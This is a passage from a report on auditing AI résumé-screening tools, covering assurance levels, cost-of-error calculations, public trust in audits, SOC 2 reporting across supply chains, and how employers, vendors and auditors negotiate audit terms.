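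That calculation leaves out the applicants. If a broken tool also cost them $400,000 in lost wages, the acceptable chance of a fault would fall below 5% (40 ÷ 840), and neither report would be good enough. The employer doesn't bear this loss, so it has little commercial reason to pay for a better audit. Applicants therefore depend on regulators to set a higher standard, or on courts to make employers pay for the harm.

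Even a good audit of a screening tool gives an individual applicant limited help. A published ratio can show that the tool recommends women at nearly the same rate as men, but not why it rejected a particular woman. She also needs to know that a tool scored her and whom to ask for a review.

Insurers can tolerate some mistakes if they insure many companies and the errors average out. But if 500 insured vendors build on one developer's model, a single hidden fault could produce 500 claims at once. An insurer therefore needs assurance about the developer as well as each vendor. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether, and expect audits to supply the standardized data insurers need to offer coverage.

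Quick cites a 2012 American study in which many investors, including professionals, wrongly thought that auditors had checked information outside the financial statements. Readers of an AI company's annual report could easily make the same mistake about a safety claim placed a few pages from the audited accounts.

### How far people trust AI audits

Most Americans want someone other than the developer to test AI. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a nationally representative Gallup survey in which 72% said independent experts should test the safety of AI systems before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should. The figures add up to more than 100%, so many people wanted more than one kind of tester.

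Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 US adults surveyed in June 2026 supported mandatory third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The question offered no neutral option, which may have increased this figure. When asked whom they trusted more to decide whether a particular model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose its developer, Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. General distrust of companies may explain part of this. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans had "a lot" or "some" trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

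These surveys show who people think should do the testing, but not whether they would believe the results. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023) comes closer to answering the second question. It combined 12 interviews with a representative survey of 302 people and found that labels can effectively communicate that an AI system is trustworthy. The labels eased worries about privacy and data protection in particular.

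*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer et al., 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system. Trust rose only among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants wanted verification most, yet they understood verification seals least. The two studies used different labels and methods, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but a vendor shouldn't assume that a seal will reassure its customers.

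People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) had mixed views on whether companies should certify themselves. One participant wanted a central system so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". Another said developers have little problem trusting systems whose model they chose, while users have the least trust. This may help explain why a vendor's engineers, unlike its customers, see an outside audit as unnecessary.

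There is little evidence that directly compares trust in internal and third-party audits. Verma and colleagues say internal audits lack public credibility, but they rely on earlier publications rather than new data. Researchers could test this better by showing employers the same audit findings, attributing them at random to the vendor's internal auditors or to an outside firm, and asking whether the employers would rent the tool. Varying the quality of the audit as well would show whether employers can tell a good audit from a bad one. If they can't, they could trust an outside firm's audit more even when it is no better than an internal one.

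### When a narrow report looks like a general endorsement

After a favorable audit, the vendor might put "independently audited for fairness" on its website. If the auditor compared only how the tool treated men and women applying for clerical jobs, the phrase is true, but an employer may conclude that the tool is also fair to older applicants and good at choosing employees. This mistake is especially likely if the employer never sees the report. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* notes that many proposed rules on AI audits don't require anyone to disclose the outcome.

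Research on financial audits gives mixed results on whether clearer reports correct readers' misunderstandings. Quick describes a 1991 British experiment in which business students read an expanded audit report. The additions changed their views but also raised their expectations about matters the report did not cover. Researchers call this a halo effect, because a good impression of one thing spreads to others. In 1997, the same three researchers found that an expanded report narrowed the gap between readers' and auditors' views without creating a new one, although it moved some readers' views further from the auditors'. An Australian study found that new wording removed some misunderstandings and introduced others.

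Teaching people about auditing has worked better. In Ireland, students misunderstood audits less after taking an auditing course. But Quick considers it impossible to educate millions of stakeholders. An employer could train the few people who buy its software, but not every applicant.

The halo effect is a reason for AI audit reports to state the audit's limits beside the conclusion rather than in an appendix. The report on the hiring tool might begin: "We compared recommendations for 2,000 men and women who applied for clerical jobs. The tool recommended women at 86% of the rate for men. We did not test for bias by age, race or disability, check whether the tool chooses good employees, or examine any version released after June."

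Auditors could also test a report's wording before they publish it, for example by giving a draft to ten recruiters and asking whether the audit covered older applicants. If it didn't and several recruiters say it did, the draft needs rewriting. Kim and colleagues have produced a template for AI assurance reports, based on accounting practice, but a template also has to work for a customer who reads one page before deciding whether to buy.

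## How the parties agree on who assures what

An employer can avoid misreading a narrow audit report by settling the audit's terms before it rents the hiring tool. These engagement terms are a written agreement on the audit's scope, criteria, access, level of assurance and reporting. The vendor usually signs them with the auditor, and the employer may never see them. The employer therefore needs to specify in its own rental contract what audit the vendor must commission and which results the employer will receive. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), from a non-profit that publishes security standards, include a check by the AI customer's auditor that its vendor contracts contain audit requirements and clear liability terms.

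### From a list of claims to a signed agreement

| Step | Who usually has more power | What can happen if the parties skip it |
|---|---|---|
| List the claims | The vendor, which knows the tool's weak points | Nobody audits an important claim, such as fairness by age |
| Rate the harm if each claim is false | The employer, which decides how to use the tool | The money goes to whatever is easiest to check |
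| Choose a level of assurance | Whoever pays | The auditor does as little as the price allows, and readers assume more |
| Assign each claim to an auditor | The vendor, which decides whom to let in | Two auditors check security and nobody checks human review |
| Fix the criteria | The vendor, which holds the data | The parties argue about what counts as a pass after seeing the results |
| Fix access | The vendor for its software, the developer for its model | The auditor discovers halfway through that the logs are off limits |
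| Fix timing and cost | The auditor, while few are qualified | The report arrives after the tool has screened a year's applicants |
| Fix liability | The vendor and the auditor, through their standard contracts | Each blames the other for a false report, and the employer bears the loss |
| Fix publication and redaction | The vendor | The vendor withholds an unfavorable report |

In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware calls the first stage "scope negotiation". Before the examination, the vendor considers which AI risks it faces and wants to reduce, and its answers later help determine the criteria. The vendor knows its product best, but it also writes the first draft of the claims, so a vendor worried about data breaches might list five about security and none about older applicants. The employer should write its own list before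 it reads the vendor's.

The parties then rate the harm. Richard Jackson of the accounting firm EY says in the same article that people tolerate much less error from AI in heart surgery than from AI that books vacations. Ema and colleagues recommend matching an audit's level, procedures and cost to the risk of the service. It makes sense to do this for each claim separately, because a single tool can involve both trivial and serious claims.

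### Choosing a level by risk and cost

Suppose each of three claims about the hiring tool has a 20% chance of being false. A limited-assurance audit of one claim costs $10,000 and has a 50% chance of detecting a false claim. A reasonable-assurance audit costs $30,000 and has a 90% chance. An employer that learns a claim is false before using the tool avoids the loss. The last three columns add the audit fee to the average remaining loss.

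| Claim | Employer's loss if false and undetected | No outside audit | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool reads résumés correctly | $50,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $31,000 |
| The vendor tests every model change | $150,000 | $30,000 | $25,000 | $33,000 |
| The tool meets the four-fifths rule | $400,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 | $38,000 |

The cheapest choice differs by claim. With these figures, limited assurance is worth buying when the possible loss exceeds $100,000, and reasonable assurance when it exceeds $250,000.

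Nobody has measured how many false claims AI audits catch, so a real employer would have to guess these rates. The answer also depends heavily on how much the employer trusts the vendor. If the employer put the chance of a false claim at 5%, the fairness claim would cost it $20,000 on average with either no audit or limited assurance, and $32,000 with reasonable assurance. A salesperson who increases the employer's trust in the vendor can therefore make an audit seem not worth buying.

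Sharing the cost has the opposite effect. If 20 customers split the fees equally, reasonable assurance becomes the cheapest choice for any loss above $12,500, which includes all three claims. This strongly favors a single audit for all of a vendor's customers. But the vendor will probably commission it, choose the auditor and test the most common jobs, so an employer with unusual jobs may learn little from it.

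### Bargaining over the terms

The employer has the most influence before it signs the contract, because its threat to leave is less believable once its recruiters depend on the tool. The frontier developer hardly needs either of the other two, since the vendor is one of many customers and the employer isn't a customer.

Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually give outside assessors non-public access through individually written contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments. Brundage and colleagues want standardized engagement terms so that companies can't shop for a favorable auditor. Without such terms, the vendor could ask five firms for proposals and pick the one that planned to examine the least. Standardized terms would require all five to price the same minimum work, though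 the vendor could still pick the cheapest firm.

Large buyers can get terms that a single employer can't. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy frontier AI, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defense. A developer that has to commission an audit to win a government contract could also show the report to its other customers at little extra cost.

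The scope also has to allow for problems that emerge during the audit. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors adjust it, but a fixed fee discourages this. The parties could set aside, say, 15% of the fee for unplanned work. Desai describes the opposite problem, in which a developer disputes a finding or pushes to narrow the scope. The terms should require the auditor to disclose any narrowing in the report.

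Liability is hard to settle because a careful auditor can still be wrong. Ema and colleagues give the example of an auditor who approves the AI in a self-driving car that later crashes, and they suggest considering exemptions or insurance to protect auditors. For the hiring tool, a fair starting point would be that the vendor pays when its claim is false and the auditor pays for careless work, up to a limit. The employer should also check that it is entitled to rely on the report, because auditors often restrict that right to their client and other named parties.

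The parties should agree on the terms of publication before anyone knows the result, because afterward the vendor will know whether it wants the report read. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. The vendor might have ten working days to do this, after which the employer receives the report with each redaction marked and explained.

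### Assurance across a supply chain

The employer relies on the vendor, and the vendor relies on the developer. According to Ema and colleagues, when an outside vendor runs the important controls and its client takes no part in them, the audit should cover the vendor's controls. But the vendor may have suppliers whose contracts don't give auditors access, and it may be unclear who would pay to audit them. Some components have no supplier to negotiate with. If the vendor extracts text from résumés with free software that volunteers maintain, the vendor's own tests have to cover that software.

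Small doubts add up along the chain. Suppose the employer relies on the developer and the vendor to protect applicants' data, and on its own staff to use the tool properly. If each of the three has an independent 5% chance of failing to do so, the chance that at least one fails is about 14%.

The Cloud Security Alliance publishes separate audit guidelines for each role. Under its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), an auditor obtains the developer's existing audit reports and certificates, then confirms that they cover the systems used for training, data handling and deployment. A genuine security certificate might cover a developer's office network but not the computers that hold its model weights. The auditor also checks which events trigger a new audit, such as an update, retraining or a change in how people use the model.

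The guidelines for customers cover what the employer controls. The auditor confirms that the customer does not "solely rely on provider audits" and that an independent assessment covers the customer's own settings and use of AI. For the hiring tool, this would include the score needed for a recommendation. The auditor also checks that the customer has a way to review new model versions and return to an old one, and that it asks the vendor and the model's developer for evidence.

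This division is sensible because each party is responsible for what it can change. But a customer's auditor can only check that the customer asked for evidence, and the developer can still refuse to provide it. Each party also has to tell the next about changes. If the developer replaces its model and tells the vendor, but the vendor has no duty to tell the employer, the employer will keep relying on a fairness audit of the old model. The developer's contract with the vendor and the vendor's contract with the employer both need a notice period for such changes.

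### How SOC 2 reports handle suppliers

Accountants already have a way to report on services that depend on other companies' services. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, which accountants write after examining a service provider's controls. According to the Journal of Accountancy, SOC 1 covers controls that matter to customers' financial reporting, while SOC 2 covers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. SOC 3 covers the same subjects as SOC 2 in a form that anyone may read.

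A SOC 2 report gives reasonable assurance. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often 6 or 12 months. Security is the only compulsory subject, and the provider chooses which of the other four to add.

The vendor can treat the developer in either of two ways:

- **The inclusive method.** The report describes the developer's relevant controls, and the auditor tests them along with the vendor's. The developer has to cooperate and make its own written statement about its controls.
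- **The carve-out method.** The report names the developer's service and lists the controls that the vendor expects the developer to have. The auditor doesn't test those controls, but does test how the vendor keeps watch on the developer, for instance by reading its SOC 2 report each year.

The inclusive method gives the employer more assurance. But a large developer has little reason to open its systems to a small customer's auditor, so the vendor will probably have to carve the developer out of the audit.

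A SOC 2 report also lists controls that the customer must run for the vendor's controls to work. The employer might have to approve any change to the score cutoff and close the accounts of recruiters who leave. If it ignores the list, a former recruiter could read applicants' files even though every control the auditor tested worked.

The employer can find the gaps by listing each control the vendor expects others to carry out and looking for evidence that someone has tested it. Suppose the vendor expects the developer to delete applications after 30 days, but the developer's SOC 2 report covers only security. The vendor's report and the developer's report may both be accurate, yet no auditor has checked whether the developer deletes the applications.

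SOC 2 covers only some of the claims about a hiring tool. If the vendor chooses to add processing integrity, that subject could include whether the software reads two-column résumés correctly. Fairness between groups is not one of the five SOC 2 subjects. Ema and colleagues likewise think that the SOC 2 criteria can cover security and privacy to some extent, but that existing criteria alone can't cover everything an AI audit should examine.

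The AICPA is revising its SOC 2 criteria. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) gives January 15, 2027 as the deadline for comments on draft criteria for judging controls. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reports a separate proposal to update the criteria for describing the provider's system. The accounting firm KPMG expects the revised criteria for controls to cover emerging technologies such as AI. An employer that signs a contract while the criteria are under revision should specify which version applies.

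### Pairing SOC 2 with technical tests

In October 2026, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organizations, which sell the offering, call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The combination addresses a weakness of SOC 2, which examines a company's controls but does not test how its AI withstands attacks.

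AIUC-1 requires red-teaming every quarter and a review of operational, legal and technical controls every year (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Different firms can do different parts. For example, the certification body BSI audits the operational controls. The Cloud Security Alliance lists certified companies in a public registry.

Quarterly testing leaves less time for results to go out of date than annual testing, but a new test is still needed after a major change. A vendor that changes its tool 200 times a year makes about 50 changes between quarterly tests. Independence is another concern, because AIUC accredits the auditors who work to its standard and also sells insurance for AI agents. It loses money when an agent it insures fails, which is a good reason to want accurate audits. But it also earns money from certification, so customers would have more reason to trust the scheme if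 a separate body accredited the auditors.

The certification may also be a poor fit for the hiring tool. The Cloud Security Alliance describes AIUC-1 as designed specifically for the risks of agents, which can trigger further actions in other systems. The hiring tool only scores applications and recommends whom to interview. An employer could reasonably accept the joint offering as evidence about security and privacy, but would still need a separate audit of selection rates.

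### The agreement for the hiring tool

The employer and the vendor might settle on these terms for six claims:

| Claim | Auditor | Level | Evidence | Frequency | Event that reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fairness:** for each type of job, the tool recommends every sex and racial group at 80% or more of the highest group's rate | Third party that both sides choose | Reasonable | Complete logs, recalculated rates, new test applications | Yearly, with quarterly figures from the vendor | A new model, new instructions or a quarterly ratio below 0.80 |
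| **Accuracy:** the tool reads at least 99% of résumés correctly | Vendor's internal auditors | Limited | 100 random résumés, compared with the extracted text | Quarterly | New text-extraction software or a cluster of complaints |
| **Security:** the vendor's controls keep unauthorized people away from applicants' data | Third party, through a SOC 2 Type 2 report | Reasonable | Access records, tests of controls, the developer's own SOC 2 report | Yearly | A breach or a new supplier |
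| **Privacy:** the vendor deletes applications after 12 months, and the developer doesn't train on them | Third party, with privacy added to the SOC 2 report | Reasonable for the vendor's part, limited for the developer's | Deletion records, the developer's terms and audit reports | Yearly | New terms from the developer or a new use of the data |
| **Human review:** a recruiter reads every application before the employer rejects it | Employer's internal auditors | Limited | Viewing times, interviews with recruiters | Twice a year | A sharp rise in applications per recruiter |
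| **Model changes:** the vendor repeats its bias test before every change | Second party, a consultant for the employer | Limited | 25 changes from the log, a fixed set of test applications | Log yearly, test applications monthly | Different answers to the test applications without notice of a change |

The fairness audit may need more than 900 applicants in each group, and an employer with a few thousand applicants a year may not have that many for any one type of job. The auditor will need to combine logs from several of the vendor's customers, so those customers' contracts have to allow it.

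The accuracy check costs little, but a single sample is weak evidence. A tool that misreads 2% of résumés falls short of the promised accuracy, but a sample of 100 would contain at most one misread résumé about 40% of the time, and the tool would pass. If the software stayed the same, it would pass four quarterly samples in a row only about 3% of the time. Internal auditors can do this work because the employer bears much of the loss when the tool misreads a good candidate's résumé, and can test a few résumés itself.

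For human review, the employer's auditors should check how long recruiters keep each application open. If a recruiter opens 500 files for three seconds each, the records will list every file as viewed even though the recruiter hasn't read any of them. The consultant who checks model changes works through the employer's ordinary account so that the vendor can't easily recognize the test applications.

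The agreement also needs a consequence for each failure. If the tool fails the fairness audit, for example, the employer could stop using its recommendations until the vendor fixes the fault and the auditor retests the tool. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for customers include checks on whether vendors must prove they fixed a problem, and whether the customer formally records that it accepts the risk when a repair is delayed.

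### When the vendor refuses access

The fairness, accuracy and model-change rows depend on gray-box access, meaning the vendor's logs, its instructions to the model and the text its software extracts. If the vendor refuses to show these to outsiders, the agreement changes as follows:

| Claim | What auditors can still do | Assurance that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Test the employer's own applicants and new test applications | Reasonable, but only for those applications |
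| Accuracy | Submit the same résumés in two layouts and compare the scores | Limited, with no outside check on the vendor's figures |
| Security | Rely on the SOC 2 report, if the vendor admits that auditor | Reasonable, or almost none without the report |
| Privacy | Rely on the SOC 2 report, because nobody can observe deletion from outside | Reasonable for the vendor's part, or none without the report |
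| Human review | Use the employer's own records | Unchanged |
| Model changes | Notice when the tool starts to give different answers | None on whether the vendor tested the change first |

The employer should first ask why the vendor refused. If the vendor is worried about its trade secrets, the parties could use an arrangement that Brundage and colleagues describe, in which a few members of the audit team read the material on the vendor's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. A vendor that rejects this too may have something to hide, or may just not want the trouble. In either case the employer knows less about the tool, so it should depend on it less. It could use the scores only to set the order in which recruiters read applications, or sign a six-month contract instead of a three-year one.

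### When the customer will not pay

If the employer refuses to pay for reasonable assurance and the vendor already buys a SOC 2 report for all its customers, only the fairness row has to change. The simplest change is to accept limited assurance. On the earlier figures, this saves $20,000 in fees but raises the employer's average loss by $32,000.

The employer could instead keep reasonable assurance and narrow the claim to its most common type of job. This works if the employer uses the tool only for that type of job, but someone will be tempted to use it for others. Sharing the cost with other customers is better than either option. The employer could also ask the vendor to pay and raise its price, which also spreads the cost if most customers stay.

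A cheaper audit should have a different label. If the parties cut the work by two-thirds and still call the result "an independent fairness audit", managers who never saw the negotiation will give it the same weight as a full audit. A report's title does not show what level of assurance it provides. Supkis Cheek notes that "assurance" is a regulated term in many cases, so her company calls its product an "evaluation report".

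### Negotiated levels or fixed minimums

Negotiation lets the parties match each audit to the risk and avoid paying for work that nobody needs. In the earlier example, a rule requiring reasonable assurance for every claim would raise the average cost of the résumé-reading claim from $10,000 to $31,000. Such costs are hardest on small vendors. A fixed rule can also be impossible to follow, because an auditor can't give reasonable assurance on a claim that nobody knows how to test.

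Negotiation works less well when the vendor and the employer both want a weak audit. The vendor wants to pass and the employer wants to pay less, so they can agree on a narrow scope. Different scopes also make reports hard to compare, even when every auditor did honest work.

The more serious objection is that rejected applicants bear part of the harm but have no say in the terms. Suppose a false promise of human review would cost the employer $60,000 and applicants $300,000. At the fees and detection rates given earlier, the employer's cheapest choice is to have no outside audit. If the parties counted the full $360,000 loss, reasonable assurance would be cheapest.

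Fixed minimums protect applicants without requiring them to negotiate, and they help employers too small to win good terms. But companies may treat the minimum as all they need to do, and legislators update rules slowly. Industry standards could change faster. Supkis Cheek expects that if the United States doesn't set its own standards soon, many narrow criteria for particular industries or technologies will become best practice. But vendors and auditors would probably write most of these criteria, so applicants could be left out of that process too.

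The best arrangement is probably a fixed minimum for claims whose failure mainly harms outsiders, and negotiation for everything else. For the hiring tool, the minimum would cover fairness, privacy and human review. It would set the criteria, the level of assurance and what the vendor or employer must publish, but auditors could still choose their methods. The vendor and the employer could negotiate the accuracy audit, since the employer has good reason to care whether the tool reads résumés correctly. Applicants also need a say in which claims the minimum covers, perhaps through a union or a group that represents job seekers, because it can't protect them on a claim that nobody thought to include.
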